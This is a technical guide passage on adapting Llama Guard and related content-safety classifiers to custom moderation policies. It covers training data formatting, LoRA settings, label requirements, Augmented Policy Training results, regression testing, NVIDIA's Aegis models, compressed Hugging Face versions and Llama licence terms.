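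A large general model can write the messages, label them, or both. This is much cheaper than paying experts, but a model trained on the results will copy the larger model's mistakes. If the larger model labels every mention of Goldman Sachs as a violation, so will the fine-tuned guard, and a test set labelled by the larger model won't reveal the problem. The deployer can use synthetic labels for training as long as people label the test set.

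### Formatting the examples

Meta provides notebooks for tuning Llama Guard on a deployer's own dataset. In *How to Finetune the model with my own data*, balaji-29 asked for documentation and received a link to the Llama Guard folder in Meta's collection of example code, now called the Llama cookbook. The cookbook's formatter takes a message, its label and the codes of any violated categories, and builds the full training prompt with the verdict at the end.

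A user has published an altered copy of Meta's ToxicChat training script on Hugging Face, and it shows the formatter's main settings:

| Setting | Effect | Value in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| `should_include_category_descriptions` | Puts the guideline under each category name | Off |
| `should_shuffle_category_codes` | Varies the categories' codes between examples | Off |
| `should_list_violated_codes` | Adds the violated codes after "unsafe" | On |
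| `explanation_position` | Sets where a written explanation goes | None |
| `should_add_examples_with_dropped_nonviolated_prompt_categories` | Adds a copy without some of the categories that the message does not violate | Off |
| `should_add_examples_with_dropped_violated_and_nonviolated_prompt_categories` | Adds a copy without the violated categories, labelled "safe" | Off |

With these values, every training example contains the same short list of category names and no guidelines. The model can learn the deployer's definitions only from the labels, and training doesn't teach it to use the list. This is acceptable if the policy will never change. A deployer who wants to edit the guidelines later should turn on the category descriptions, shuffling and both kinds of category dropping.

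Turning on the last two settings may not be enough, because the script keeps only the first item the formatter returns for each message and would probably discard any extra copies. The deployer can check this by counting the training items before and after changing the settings. The copy also assigns every violation to category 12, which would teach the wrong codes to a model that has to tell several categories apart.

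The deployer also chooses which tokens count towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The copied script counts every token, including the instructions and the category list. A prompt with Meta's 14 long guidelines has more than 650 tokens and the verdict only a few, so the verdict makes up less than 1% of the tokens the model learns to predict. The training software in Anyscale's *Instruction tuning* counts only the answer. This suits a guard model better, because the deployer doesn't need the model to predict what users will write.

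Anyscale's *Bring any Hugging Face model* shows how to fine-tune Llama Guard 2 with LoRA on NVIDIA's Aegis safety data. Its sample item lists 13 categories, each with a guideline on what the model should not do and, for nearly all categories, what it can do. The user in the sample asks how to hot-wire a car, and the correct answer is "unsafe" and "O3", the code for criminal planning. Anyscale formats the text to match Llama Guard 2's original prompt so that fine-tuning can build on what the model already learned, and tells deployers to keep using that format after training.

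The guide's codes, for example, begin with "O", while Llama Guard 2's begin with "S", so an application written for the default codes would not recognise the trained model's output. The guide also gives two markers for the end of the answer, and a model trained with one that the server doesn't recognise may keep generating text after the verdict. Anyscale is retiring the tool in favour of two open-source ones, Llama Factory and Axolotl, but the codes and end marker need checking with those too. For Llama Guard 4, Meta points to a helper function in the cookbook that inserts a given list of categories into the prompt, and a deployer can compare its training items with that function's output.

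### One message under two versions of a policy

Copies with a changed policy give the model a reason to read the category list. Suppose the licensed cannabis seller has a separate category for cannabis sales. Version A of its guideline forbids only help with sales to minors. The seller then writes version B, which also forbids comparing products by strength. A customer's message, "Which of your edibles is the strongest?", can produce four training items:

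| Policy in the prompt | Categories | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | S1 Violent Crimes, S2 Cannabis Sales, S3 Privacy | safe |
| Version B | S1 Violent Crimes, S2 Cannabis Sales, S3 Privacy | unsafe, S2 |
| Version B without Violent Crimes | S1 Cannabis Sales, S2 Privacy | unsafe, S1 |
| Version B without Cannabis Sales | S1 Violent Crimes, S2 Privacy | safe |

The first two items differ only in the guideline text, and the third gives the same category a new code.

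The set also needs messages whose label is the same under both versions, such as a question about delivery times (safe) and a request to sell to a 16-year-old (unsafe). Without them, the model could learn that version B's wording always means "unsafe".

### Full training or LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to selected ones. In *SEALGuard*'s notation, a layer with an h × h weight matrix W becomes

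W + ΔW, where ΔW = AB

Here A has h rows and r columns, B has r rows and h columns, and training changes only A and B. The rank r is much smaller than h. If h is 4,096 and r is 16, the full matrix has 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Training all the weights commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight for the model, its gradients and the optimiser state, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model before any text is loaded. With LoRA, the fixed weights take about 16 GB at two bytes each and the added weights take little more, so one large GPU is enough. The deployer can also store a separate set of added weights for each product, and can remove them to get the original model back.

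Published runs give some starting values:

| | Inan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *IndicGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct | Gemma 3 |
| LoRA | None described | None described | Rank 16, on attention and feed-forward layers |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Passes over the data | About 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 2, probably per GPU | 128 | 4 |
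| Hardware | Eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each | H100 GPUs | Not listed with the settings |

*IndicGuard* (2026), a 23-category guard model for Indian languages, limits each training item to 2,048 tokens. A deployer with long guidelines needs a higher limit, because the verdict comes last and cutting off the end of a long item would remove it. *IndicGuard* also saves and tests a copy of the model every 1,500 steps, so its developers can go back to an earlier copy if further training makes the model worse.

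*SEALGuard* (2025) uses LoRA to build a guard for Southeast Asian languages. Both projects started from models that were already multilingual and taught them to classify, rather than teaching Llama Guard new languages. This is a sensible alternative for a deployer whose guard model fails mainly because of the users' language.

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can still lose old abilities, so it needs the same tests as a fully fine-tuned one. *SEALGuard* argues that LoRA preserves the model's language ability because it keeps the original weights fixed. Removing the added weights does undo the change, but they affect every output while they are in use.

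### How many labels Llama Guard needs

Meta's ToxicChat experiment is the best-known evidence on how much data fine-tuning needs. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the first Llama Guard on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data, then did the same with Llama 2 7B, the model they had built it from. Before this training, Llama Guard had reached an AUPRC of 0.626 by prompting alone. It did better than Llama 2 7B when both were trained on the same amount of data, and after training on 20% of the data it performed about as well as Llama 2 7B trained on all of it.

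Earlier guard training therefore saved about four fifths of the labels, even though it used a different taxonomy. For a dataset of ToxicChat's size, 20% of the training data is at most 2,000 messages, which a small team could label. The number of violations was probably much lower, since most real conversations are harmless.

The comparison favors Llama Guard, however, because Llama 2 7B had no instruction tuning. Before fine-tuning, it produced only malformed answers, and Inan and colleagues set its score to zero. It needed some of the labels just to learn to answer "safe" or "unsafe", which a current chat model can already do. On the financial policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat Llama Guard 3 8B before either was fine-tuned on it. The ToxicChat result is a good reason to prefer Llama Guard to a raw base model, but it doesn't show that Llama Guard is a better starting point than an instruction-tuned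 model.

ToxicChat's policy is also close to what Llama Guard was already trained on, because its general definition of offensive content overlaps with hate and sexual content. Rules about competitors or impartial financial advice overlap less with that training, so a bank will probably need more labels to get the same improvement.

The number of examples alone is a poor guide to how well the model will score on a category. In Meta's original dataset, Sexual Content had 283 labelled user messages and an AUPRC of 0.692, while Regulated or Controlled Substances had 566 and reached 0.944. Criminal Planning had 3,915 but scored slightly lower, at 0.927. Drug requests may be easier to recognise, and AUPRC also depends on how common each category is in the test set.

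A deployer can estimate how many labels its own policy needs by repeating Meta's method on a small scale. It fine-tunes the model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of its labels and measures recall each time at the same false positive rate. If recall still rises clearly between the 50% and 100% runs, more labels should help. If it has levelled off, the money is better spent on checking labels or clarifying guidelines. Repeating the test with an instruction-tuned model of similar size would show which model reaches higher recall with the same labels.

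### What ordinary fine-tuning can damage

The ToxicChat experiment tested the model only on the policy it was learning. Liu and colleagues, who compared guard models with general models, also measured how fine-tuning affected performance on other policies. They trained two small instruction-tuned models on 24,096 user messages from Aegis 2.0, then tested both models on Aegis and on FinancialRisk, whose policy was unfamiliar to them.

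| Model and training | Aegis, F1 for verdicts | Aegis, F1 for naming categories | FinancialRisk, F1 for verdicts | FinancialRisk, F1 for naming categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, untouched | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct, untouched | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
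| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked well on Aegis, but on FinancialRisk it almost eliminated both models' already weak ability to identify the violated category.

Fine-tuning had a mixed effect on verdicts. Llama's F1 on FinancialRisk rose from 0.54 to 0.71, but only because the model had flagged nearly everything before fine-tuning. Training raised its precision from 0.38 to 0.99 and cut its recall from 0.98 to 0.55. The fine-tuned model missed 92% of the impartiality violations. Gemma started with a much better balance of precision and recall, and its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.75. Gemma's result is the more relevant warning for a deployer that starts with a capable model, because fine-tuning has more room to make that model worse.

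The failure to name categories may come from memorising what the codes mean in Aegis, where S3 stands for criminal planning. S3 has a similar meaning in Do-Not-Answer, illegal activity, and the fine-tuned Llama model scored an F1 of 0.76 for that category. It scored 0.04 or less for each of the other 11, whose codes have different meanings in Aegis. None of FinancialRisk's codes match those of Aegis, and the model failed on all eight.

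This explanation doesn't fit the result on AILuminate. Most of the codes that Liu and colleagues list for AILuminate match those of Aegis, yet the model's F1 for naming AILuminate categories was only 0.16. Even so, varying the codes during training takes almost no extra work, and a deployer that renumbers its categories without doing so takes an obvious risk.

Both models were small and general-purpose, so the damage may be larger or smaller for Llama Guard. Its original training included shuffled category codes and deleted categories, which could make it more robust. But further training on one fixed list does not reinforce what it learned from those variations.

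### Augmented Policy Training

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose Augmented Policy Training, which keeps every original example and adds one copy of each with a changed policy, for 48,192 examples in all. The copies come from two methods.

Category deletion removes one to five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If a message is a violation, at least one of the categories it violates stays in the list, so deletion doesn't change whether a message is labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

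Guideline editing turns allowed messages into violations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, read each allowed message together with the policy and had three options:

1. Widen the guideline of the category that the message came closest to violating.
2. If no category came close, write a new one that the message violates.
3. If the message was harmless under any reasonable policy, leave it as it was.

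For example, a request for a list of perverse words to call someone is labeled safe in Aegis, but it violates the edited Harassment guideline, which forbids requesting or providing lists of insults. An edited category appears in 2,964 copies and a new one in 4,788, while the other 16,344 use deletion.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately, training Llama 3.2 1B Instruct each time and measuring verdicts on FinancialRisk:

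| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis only | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Aegis with duplicated examples | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| With shuffled categories | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| With deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With deletion and guideline editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| With all three | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Duplicating the data didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come from a larger training set. Guideline editing alone made the model flag far too much. Every edited copy has the label "unsafe", so a model can fit those copies by treating any unfamiliar policy text as a sign of a violation. Liu and colleagues say that this model flagged every message, but its precision of 0.50 is too high for that, because at most about 39% of the messages are violations. Adding deletion gave the model changed policies with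 "safe" labels too, and precision recovered to 0.90.

Part of the gain may also come from the higher share of violations in the finished training set. It contains 32,164 violations, or 67% of the total, compared with 51% in the original Aegis data. A model trained on more "unsafe" labels tends to flag more, regardless of the policy. The duplicated data doesn't rule this out. However, a higher share of violations can't easily explain why F1 for naming categories rose from 0.02 to 0.39, so the model probably did learn to use the list better.

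The results also have limits that matter to a deployer:

- On Gemma, the method's F1 for verdicts on FinancialRisk was 0.80, against 0.81 for the untouched model. On Do-Not-Answer, its recall was 0.57, below both ordinary fine-tuning (0.64) and no training at all (0.74).
- Liu and colleagues used 800 other FinancialRisk messages for validation while they developed the models. The financial policy was absent from the training data, but it could still influence which version they chose.
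- The trained 1B model beat the untouched Llama Guard 3 8B on FinancialRisk verdicts, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.65. Llama Guard still named the categories better, 0.53 against 0.39.

The higher F1 can also mislead a deployer whose violations are rare. The published precision and recall imply that ordinary fine-tuning wrongly flagged at most about 0.35% of the allowed financial messages, and Augmented Policy Training at most about 5.5%. At those maximum rates, if 100 of 10,000 messages were violations, ordinary fine-tuning would catch 55 of them and raise about 35 false alarms, while Augmented Policy Training would catch 78 and raise about 540. A higher threshold might give Augmented Policy Training a better balance, but Liu and colleagues report no results at other thresholds.

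### Which policy changes the copies cover

Meta's original method and Augmented Policy Training teach different lessons:

| Change to the policy | Change of label | First Llama Guard | Augmented Policy Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove categories that the message does not violate | None | Yes | Yes |
| Remove every category that it violates | "Unsafe" to "safe" | Yes | No |
| Widen a guideline or add a category | "Safe" to "unsafe" | No | Yes |
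| Narrow a guideline or add an exception | "Unsafe" to "safe" | No | No |

The last row describes the cannabis seller, who needs the model to permit something the default guideline forbids. Meta also reversed labels by rewriting the policy in its synthetic examples for Llama Guard 2, which may have included this case. Liu and colleagues left this case out because a violation can fall under several categories, and a program would have to rewrite all of them correctly to make the message safe. A deployer with one specific exception has an easier job, because its staff know which messages the exception covers and can check each one against the other categories by hand.

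Edited policies also add a new source of label noise. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal. Claude added a category on the ethical treatment of animals and labelled the question "unsafe". But the new guideline forbids advocating the consumption of certain animals and allows factual information about animal farming, and the user only asked a question. A human reviewer could reasonably choose either label.

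The instructions to Claude made such cases more likely. They describe the existing guidelines as "far from comprehensive" and ask for a violation unless the message is clearly harmless. About 65% of the allowed messages became violations. Liu and colleagues inspected the new categories by hand and found them varied, with about 30% on manipulation, but they report no error rate for the labels. A deployer using this method should have people label a sample of the edited copies without seeing the synthetic labels, then drop the types of edit for which the two sets of labels often differ.

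The new categories also create a shortcut. Aegis has 12 categories, and Liu and colleagues added a thirteenth only to prompts in which the message violates it. A model could learn that a list of 13 categories always means "unsafe". The deployer can prevent this by adding the new categories to prompts for unrelated messages and leaving those messages' labels unchanged.

### Retesting old and new categories

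Fine-tuning can change a model's verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so a fine-tuned model needs a new threshold and more tests than an edited prompt does. *Adding Llama Guard notebooks*, a proposed addition to Meta's example code, includes a notebook that runs a labelled dataset through the model and prints its average precision. This metric summarizes the precision-recall curve and is similar to AUPRC.

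| Test messages | Problem that they can reveal |
|---|---|
| The untouched part of the test set for the new policy | The training didn't improve the rule it was meant to improve |
| Violations and hard negatives for the old categories | The model has lost something it could do before |
| Messages with opposite correct verdicts under two policies | The model no longer follows changes to the guidelines |
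| A random sample of ordinary messages | False alarms have become too common |

*Adding Llama Guard notebooks* computes the score for "unsafe" as one minus the probability of "safe". This is close to the actual probability of "unsafe" while the model puts almost all its probability on those two words. But if fine-tuning has damaged the output format, a malformed answer would count as a confident "unsafe", so the deployer should also count how many outputs are neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

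Fine-tuning can make the model worse at detecting violations of the old categories if the training data leaves them out. Suppose the bank fine-tunes Llama Guard on 2,000 messages about competitors and savings accounts. None of them concerns self-harm, so nothing in the training data would correct the model if its scores for self-harm messages drifted downwards. If every prompt includes the full category list but only S15 is ever violated, the model may even learn that the other 14 never apply.

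The bank can reduce this risk by mixing in violations and hard negatives from the categories it wants to keep. If it has no labels for them, it can use the original Llama Guard's verdicts on suitable messages. This preserves the original model's mistakes along with its abilities, but that is acceptable when the aim is to keep the old behaviour. The right proportion of old to new examples depends on the policy and the model, but an equal mix is a reasonable first attempt. The second row of the table shows whether it was enough.

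### Policies that change often

Training is a poor choice for a rule the deployer expects to rewrite soon. Each change requires new labels, another training run and more tests. If a policy changes every month and each update takes two weeks, the deployed model follows an outdated rule about half the time.

A deployer can fine-tune the model on rules that rarely change, such as a ban on sales to minors, and handle temporary rules with the prompt, retrieved examples or a word list. For this to work, the fine-tuned model must still respond to edits in the prompt, an ability that ordinary fine-tuning can damage.

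Old labels remain useful after a policy change if the deployer has stored the policy text with them. When the cannabis seller replaces version A with version B, the question about the strongest edible is no longer safe. Its old "safe" label would be wrong with version B in the prompt, but it is still correct with version A. The old and new examples therefore form a training pair with the same question and opposite verdicts, without needing a general model to invent the policy edit. After several changes, the seller would have a collection of such pairs drawn from its own rules.

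The same approach suits a company whose products have different policies. Inan and colleagues suggest fine-tuning Llama Guard on several taxonomies and choosing one in the prompt at inference. The company then maintains one model for all its products, but it has to retest every policy after each training run, because labels added for one product can change the verdicts for another.

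## What the adapted models on Hugging Face show about practice

Hugging Face hosts Meta's Llama Guard models and derivatives that other people have made by altering their weights. Searches mostly turn up compressed versions that keep Meta's policy, so they offer little evidence of which policy adaptations work. NVIDIA made the best-documented change of policy, but its later guard models start from a general chat model instead of Llama Guard.

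### A sample of eleven models

An uploader can name the original model in a page's metadata, and Hugging Face then lists the upload under the original as a fine-tune, an adapter or a compressed version. An adapter is a file of LoRA weights that works only with the original model. These lists can miss models. For example, the page for Red Hat AI's compressed Llama Guard 4 has a warning that its metadata is empty or missing. Searching by name can also return models that contain no Llama Guard weights, such as the one in Ecosyste.ms' *LlamaGuard*, which is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B.

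The following counts cover eleven models found by web search as of December 2026. They are not a census of the site.

| Version | Plain copies | Compressed or converted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An account called project-free-llama uploaded the sample's two plain copies, one of Llama Guard 4 and one of Llama Guard 3 1B. The two fine-tuned models, both NVIDIA adapters for the first Llama Guard, are the only ones in the sample that change the policy. Fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 may well exist, but they are harder to find than compressed ones.

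### Compressed versions

Compression stores each weight in fewer bits. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights and takes about 24 GB at 16 bits each. At 4 bits, it would take about 6 GB, which fits on a much cheaper GPU. Some uploads also change the file format. GGUF files run in llama.cpp, a program for ordinary computers. The model in Featherless AI's *VincentGOURBIN/Llama-Guard-3-8B* uses MLX, a format for Apple hardware.

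Red Hat AI's page compares its compressed version of Llama Guard 4 with the original on 39 public datasets. To compress the model, Red Hat ran 1,024 sample conversations through it and used them to choose 4-bit values that keep each layer's output close to the original. Red Hat left the output layer and the parts that process images at full precision.

| Test | Original F1 | Compressed F1 | Original recall | Compressed recall |
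|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 39 datasets | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.571 | 0.563 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.780 |
| ToxicChat | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.519 | 0.508 |
| XSTest | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.780 | 0.765 |
| DecodingTrust Stereotypes | 0.591 | 0.540 | 0.419 | 0.370 |
| I-Controversial | 0.596 | 0.621 | 0.425 | 0.450 |

The average loss is small, but recall on the stereotypes dataset fell by five points. A deployer that cares most about one category should therefore test that category separately after compression.

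Recall fell on 28 datasets, rose on 8 and stayed the same on 3. On ToxicChat, XSTest and OpenAI's data, the published figures imply that precision rose by about one point while recall fell by about one. The compressed model apparently flags slightly less content, so a slightly lower threshold might recover the lost recall. The figures are less useful for judging false alarms, because the scores imply a precision of 1 on more than half of the datasets, as they would if those datasets contained only violations.

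As far as the page shows, Red Hat's results also apply only to Meta's policy. The compression script formats its sample conversations with the default template, and the page reports no test with edited categories. A deployer with its own policy can run the same script with its own prompts. If it also fine-tunes the model, it should compress the fine-tuned weights and run the final tests on the compressed model, which is the one its customers will use.

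Individuals have uploaded other compressed versions. One of them, who posted *Llama-Guard-3-8B GGUF Models*, wants to know how small a model can get and still work. That page and *GGUF and "i-matrix" quantized versions of meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B* both repeat Meta's description of the original model. When such a page also repeats Meta's test scores, readers can easily mistake them for the compressed model's scores.

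Community files can still end up in products. The deployment command in Modular's *8B Q6 K* downloads a 6-bit version of Llama Guard 3 8B from an account called legraphista. A deployer that copies the command may not notice that it is running weights Meta did not produce.

Llama Guard 4 has been harder to convert. When senaro asked for a GGUF version, they were told the conversion might fail. Compressed versions exist in other formats, such as tengsnake's 4-bit *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4*.

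### NVIDIA's Aegis models

NVIDIA fine-tuned the first Llama Guard because Meta's categories were too broad for its customers. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aegis* that Llama Guard did not separate violence from hate, or sexual content about minors from other sexual content. They wrote a taxonomy with 13 main risk categories and added a Needs Caution label for ambiguous messages.

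The opening messages came from the same Anthropic collection that Inan and colleagues used for Llama Guard, and the replies came from Mistral, an open model. Twelve annotators labelled the conversations, with at least three labels for each, and agreed about 74% of the time. The models in the paper used 11,000 examples. The team had labelled about 26,000 by the time of publication, but only 91 of those labels were for threats and 66 for sexual content about minors.

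Ghosh and colleagues kept Llama Guard's prompt format, replaced the categories and guidelines, and trained rank-16 LoRA weights for three passes over the data. They trained a defensive version to treat Needs Caution messages as unsafe and a permissive version to treat them as safe.

| Model | OpenAI data, AUPRC | OpenAI data, F1 | ToxicChat, AUPRC | ToxicChat, F1 | Aegis test set, AUPRC | Aegis test set, F1 |
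|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.845 | 0.76 | 0.664 | 0.58 | 0.930 | 0.62 |
| Defensive version | 0.844 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.64 | 0.941 | 0.85 |
| Permissive version | 0.847 | 0.77 | 0.703 | 0.68 | 0.941 | 0.76 |

On the Aegis test set, the defensive version's F1 is 23 points higher than Llama Guard's, but its AUPRC is only about one point higher. AUPRC covers all thresholds, so the original model was already separating most violations from allowed messages. Its F1 was probably low because the usual threshold was a poor fit for the new policy. A deployer might have gotten much of the improvement by changing the threshold instead of training the model.

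It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from training rather than the prompt. The original Llama Guard had its default categories in the prompt, while the fine-tuned versions had NVIDIA's. The comparison doesn't include the original model with NVIDIA's categories, which is the first thing a deployer would try.

The two versions have almost the same AUPRC on every dataset, so they probably differ mainly in how readily they flag a message. On OpenAI's data, the defensive version has a lower F1 than the original even though its AUPRC is almost the same. On the Aegis test set, the permissive version may have a lower F1 by design. In that set, 148 of the 1,199 messages are ambiguous, and if they count as violations, the permissive version is supposed to miss them. A deployer that wants a strict product and a lenient one should first try one model with two thresholds.

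NVIDIA's Needs Caution label is worth copying. Its later instructions to annotators include an example message in which someone says that of course the other person wants to hurt them. The message could be a joke, a line from a story or a sign of danger. If annotators have to choose between safe and unsafe, they will choose differently, and the disagreement won't show in the training data. With a third label, the deployer can decide later how to treat such messages, and can treat them differently for a game and a bank.

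Ghosh and colleagues' tests don't establish their claim that the fine-tuned models are highly adaptable to new policies. When they tested on OpenAI's data and ToxicChat, the prompt still contained NVIDIA's taxonomy. The results show that a model prompted with NVIDIA's policy also catches many violations of other policies, but not whether it would follow a different policy in its prompt.

### Choosing between models with feedback

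Aegis also includes a way to adapt without retraining. It keeps several guard models, called experts, and learns from human moderators' feedback which one to trust. Each expert i starts with a weight of 1. For every message, the system picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After feedback, it lowers the weight of experts that were wrong. The standard rule for this is

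new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

where the loss is larger for a worse verdict and η sets how fast the weights change. If moderators at a games company keep overturning the defensive version's flags, the permissive version gradually takes over.

The method guarantees that expected regret, the system's total loss minus that of the single best expert, grows no faster than √(T log K) over T messages with K experts. With three experts and 10,000 messages, that is about 105, or roughly 0.01 per message, up to a constant factor. The guarantee is relative to the existing experts, so if none of them recognises questions about competitors, feedback won't create one that does.

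At least one of these models is now part of another product. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, a filter for the company's video-generating models, combines the defensive version with a keyword blocklist and two other components. The permissive version, *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Permissive-1.0*, is also public, and its page links to the training dataset.

### NVIDIA's move to a general model

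NVIDIA's next guard model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, don't appear to give a reason for the change. They criticise Llama Guard's training data for being closed, which makes it hard for other researchers to build on, but don't connect this to their choice of starting model.

| Model | Starting model | Training or dataset size | LoRA rank |
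|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, both versions | Llama Guard 7B | 11,000 examples | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | About 25,000 conversations, 5,000 refusals and 8,000 topic-following examples | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 386,661 examples in nine languages, including test data | 8 |

*AEGIS2.0* compares its new model with Llama Guard 3 8B and with the base model before fine-tuning. The scores are F1 on public datasets, and the last column is the mean of the other four.

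| Model | OpenAI, users' messages | WildGuard, users' messages | WildGuard, replies | XSTest, replies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untouched | 0.706 | 0.806 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.738 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.790 |
| NVIDIA's fine-tuned model | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| The same with topic-following data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |

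Ghosh and colleagues list an average of 0.764 for Llama Guard 3 8B, but the four scores in their table average 0.790. Using that figure cuts the best NVIDIA model's lead from about five points to less than three, and Llama Guard remains better on XSTest. The result is still encouraging for a deployer with a large set of labels, because fine-tuning a general model with LoRA matched or slightly beat Meta's own guard training, which started from the same family of models. One pass over the data took about 15 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so labelling took more resources than training.

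A deployer should label the user's message and the reply separately from the start. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a polite refusal of a dangerous request was labelled "unsafe". Training on those labels gave an F1 of only 0.511 on WildGuard's replies. F1 rose to 0.753 after three general models labelled the replies separately.

Guidelines made little difference. With refusals in the training data, prompts with full guidelines averaged 0.812 and prompts with only the names of the core categories averaged 0.813. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the model already understood the categories from their names. That is plausible for violence or hate speech, but a model can't infer a bank's own definition of impartial advice from a name. The prompt in NVIDIA's NemoGuard documentation lists only category names, so a deployer that adds guidelines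 has to check whether the model uses them.

Adding topic-following data helped with new categories. These are conversations in which a chatbot has a set task, such as helping a customer close a bank account, and the model must recognise questions that fall outside it. Ghosh and colleagues then put four new categories in the prompt and tested on synthetic messages:

| New category | F1 without topic-following data | F1 with it |
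|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Requests for sexual or otherwise unsuitable images | 0.699 | 0.772 |

All four improved, although many of the published examples are easy cases, such as a message urging people to put all their money into Dogecoin. For a rule like the one against discussing competitors, topic-following examples are probably closer to the task than ordinary safety data. The bank could build some from its own conversations by marking harmless questions that its chatbot should still decline.

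### Extending the policy to more languages

For its third version, NVIDIA kept the taxonomy and extended the data from English to eight more languages. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) used one general model to pick out messages tied to a particular culture and another to adapt them to the target culture. They then machine-translated all the messages and translated them back into English, keeping a message only if an existing guard model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. A deployer could use this check on its own translated labelled messages, although it also discards good translations when the back-translation introduces an error.

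On eight multilingual tests, the new model averaged an F1 of 84.2, compared with 63.9 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 57.8 for Llama Guard 4. Part of this gap reflects the policy, because two of the tests come from NVIDIA's own dataset. On replies in that dataset, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 78.5 with NVIDIA's prompt, compared with 60.5 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 85.5 for the new model. Joshi and colleagues also found that going from two training languages to four raised F1 on users' messages from 79.1 to 84.3, but going from four to twelve added only one more point.

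NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) says that the prompt may include categories the model wasn't trained on, but the scores it lists don't test this. Its list of training sources also doesn't mention the topic-following data that had improved results on new categories. It therefore gives deployers no evidence that version 3 handles new categories better than the older model. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a separate reasoning model for custom policies that NVIDIA has since released, built on Google's Gemma 3.

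### What the hub leaves out

Both fine-tuned Llama Guard models in the sample have a documented policy, dataset and evaluation. But they come from one company and one paper, so they can't show how well people usually document such models. Companies also have good reasons not to publish their models. A fine-tuned model can reveal, for example, what a bank considers misconduct, and people could use it to practise evading the filter.

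A deployer that rewrites a guideline, adds examples or changes the threshold has no file to upload to Hugging Face, and these are the easiest changes to make. Deployers can also run fine-tuned models privately on a hosting service. Cloudflare's page for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B lists support for LoRA, which suggests that customers could use their own adapters there. The small number of fine-tuned models in the sample is therefore weak evidence of how many deployers fine-tune.

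Download counts don't settle the question either. CloudPrice's *meta llama guard 4 12b* lists about 74,000 downloads a month for the original Llama Guard 4, while Red Hat's compressed version had 19 in the month shown on its page. A server that downloads the model at every restart can add many downloads, while a company that downloads it once and runs it for a year adds one, and deployers that use a hosted copy add none. The CloudPrice figures may also be old, since the page still lists Groq as a provider.

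### What the licences require

The licence for each Llama Guard version depends on the Llama generation behind it. Under the current rules, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, anyone who distributes a Llama model, or a product that incorporates one, must supply a copy of the licence. The product must also display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example near the top of a page about the feature. These rules apply even to a deployer that has only edited the prompt, if its product includes Llama Guard. Copies of the model must also come with a text file containing Meta's copyright notice.

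| Version | Licence | Required start of a distributed fine-tuned model's name | Using its outputs to train other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | None | Only Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 | "Llama 3" | Restricted |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 or 3.2 | "Llama" | Allowed with attribution |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | "Llama" | Allowed with attribution |

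The Llama 2 terms come from Meta (2023), and the naming rule for Llama 3 from Meta's licence for that generation.

The last column matters to a deployer that uses Llama Guard to label training data. The deployer can't use the first version's verdicts to train a guard based on Gemma or Qwen. It can use Llama Guard 3's, but if it publishes the resulting model, the name must begin with "Llama", even though the model contains no Llama weights.

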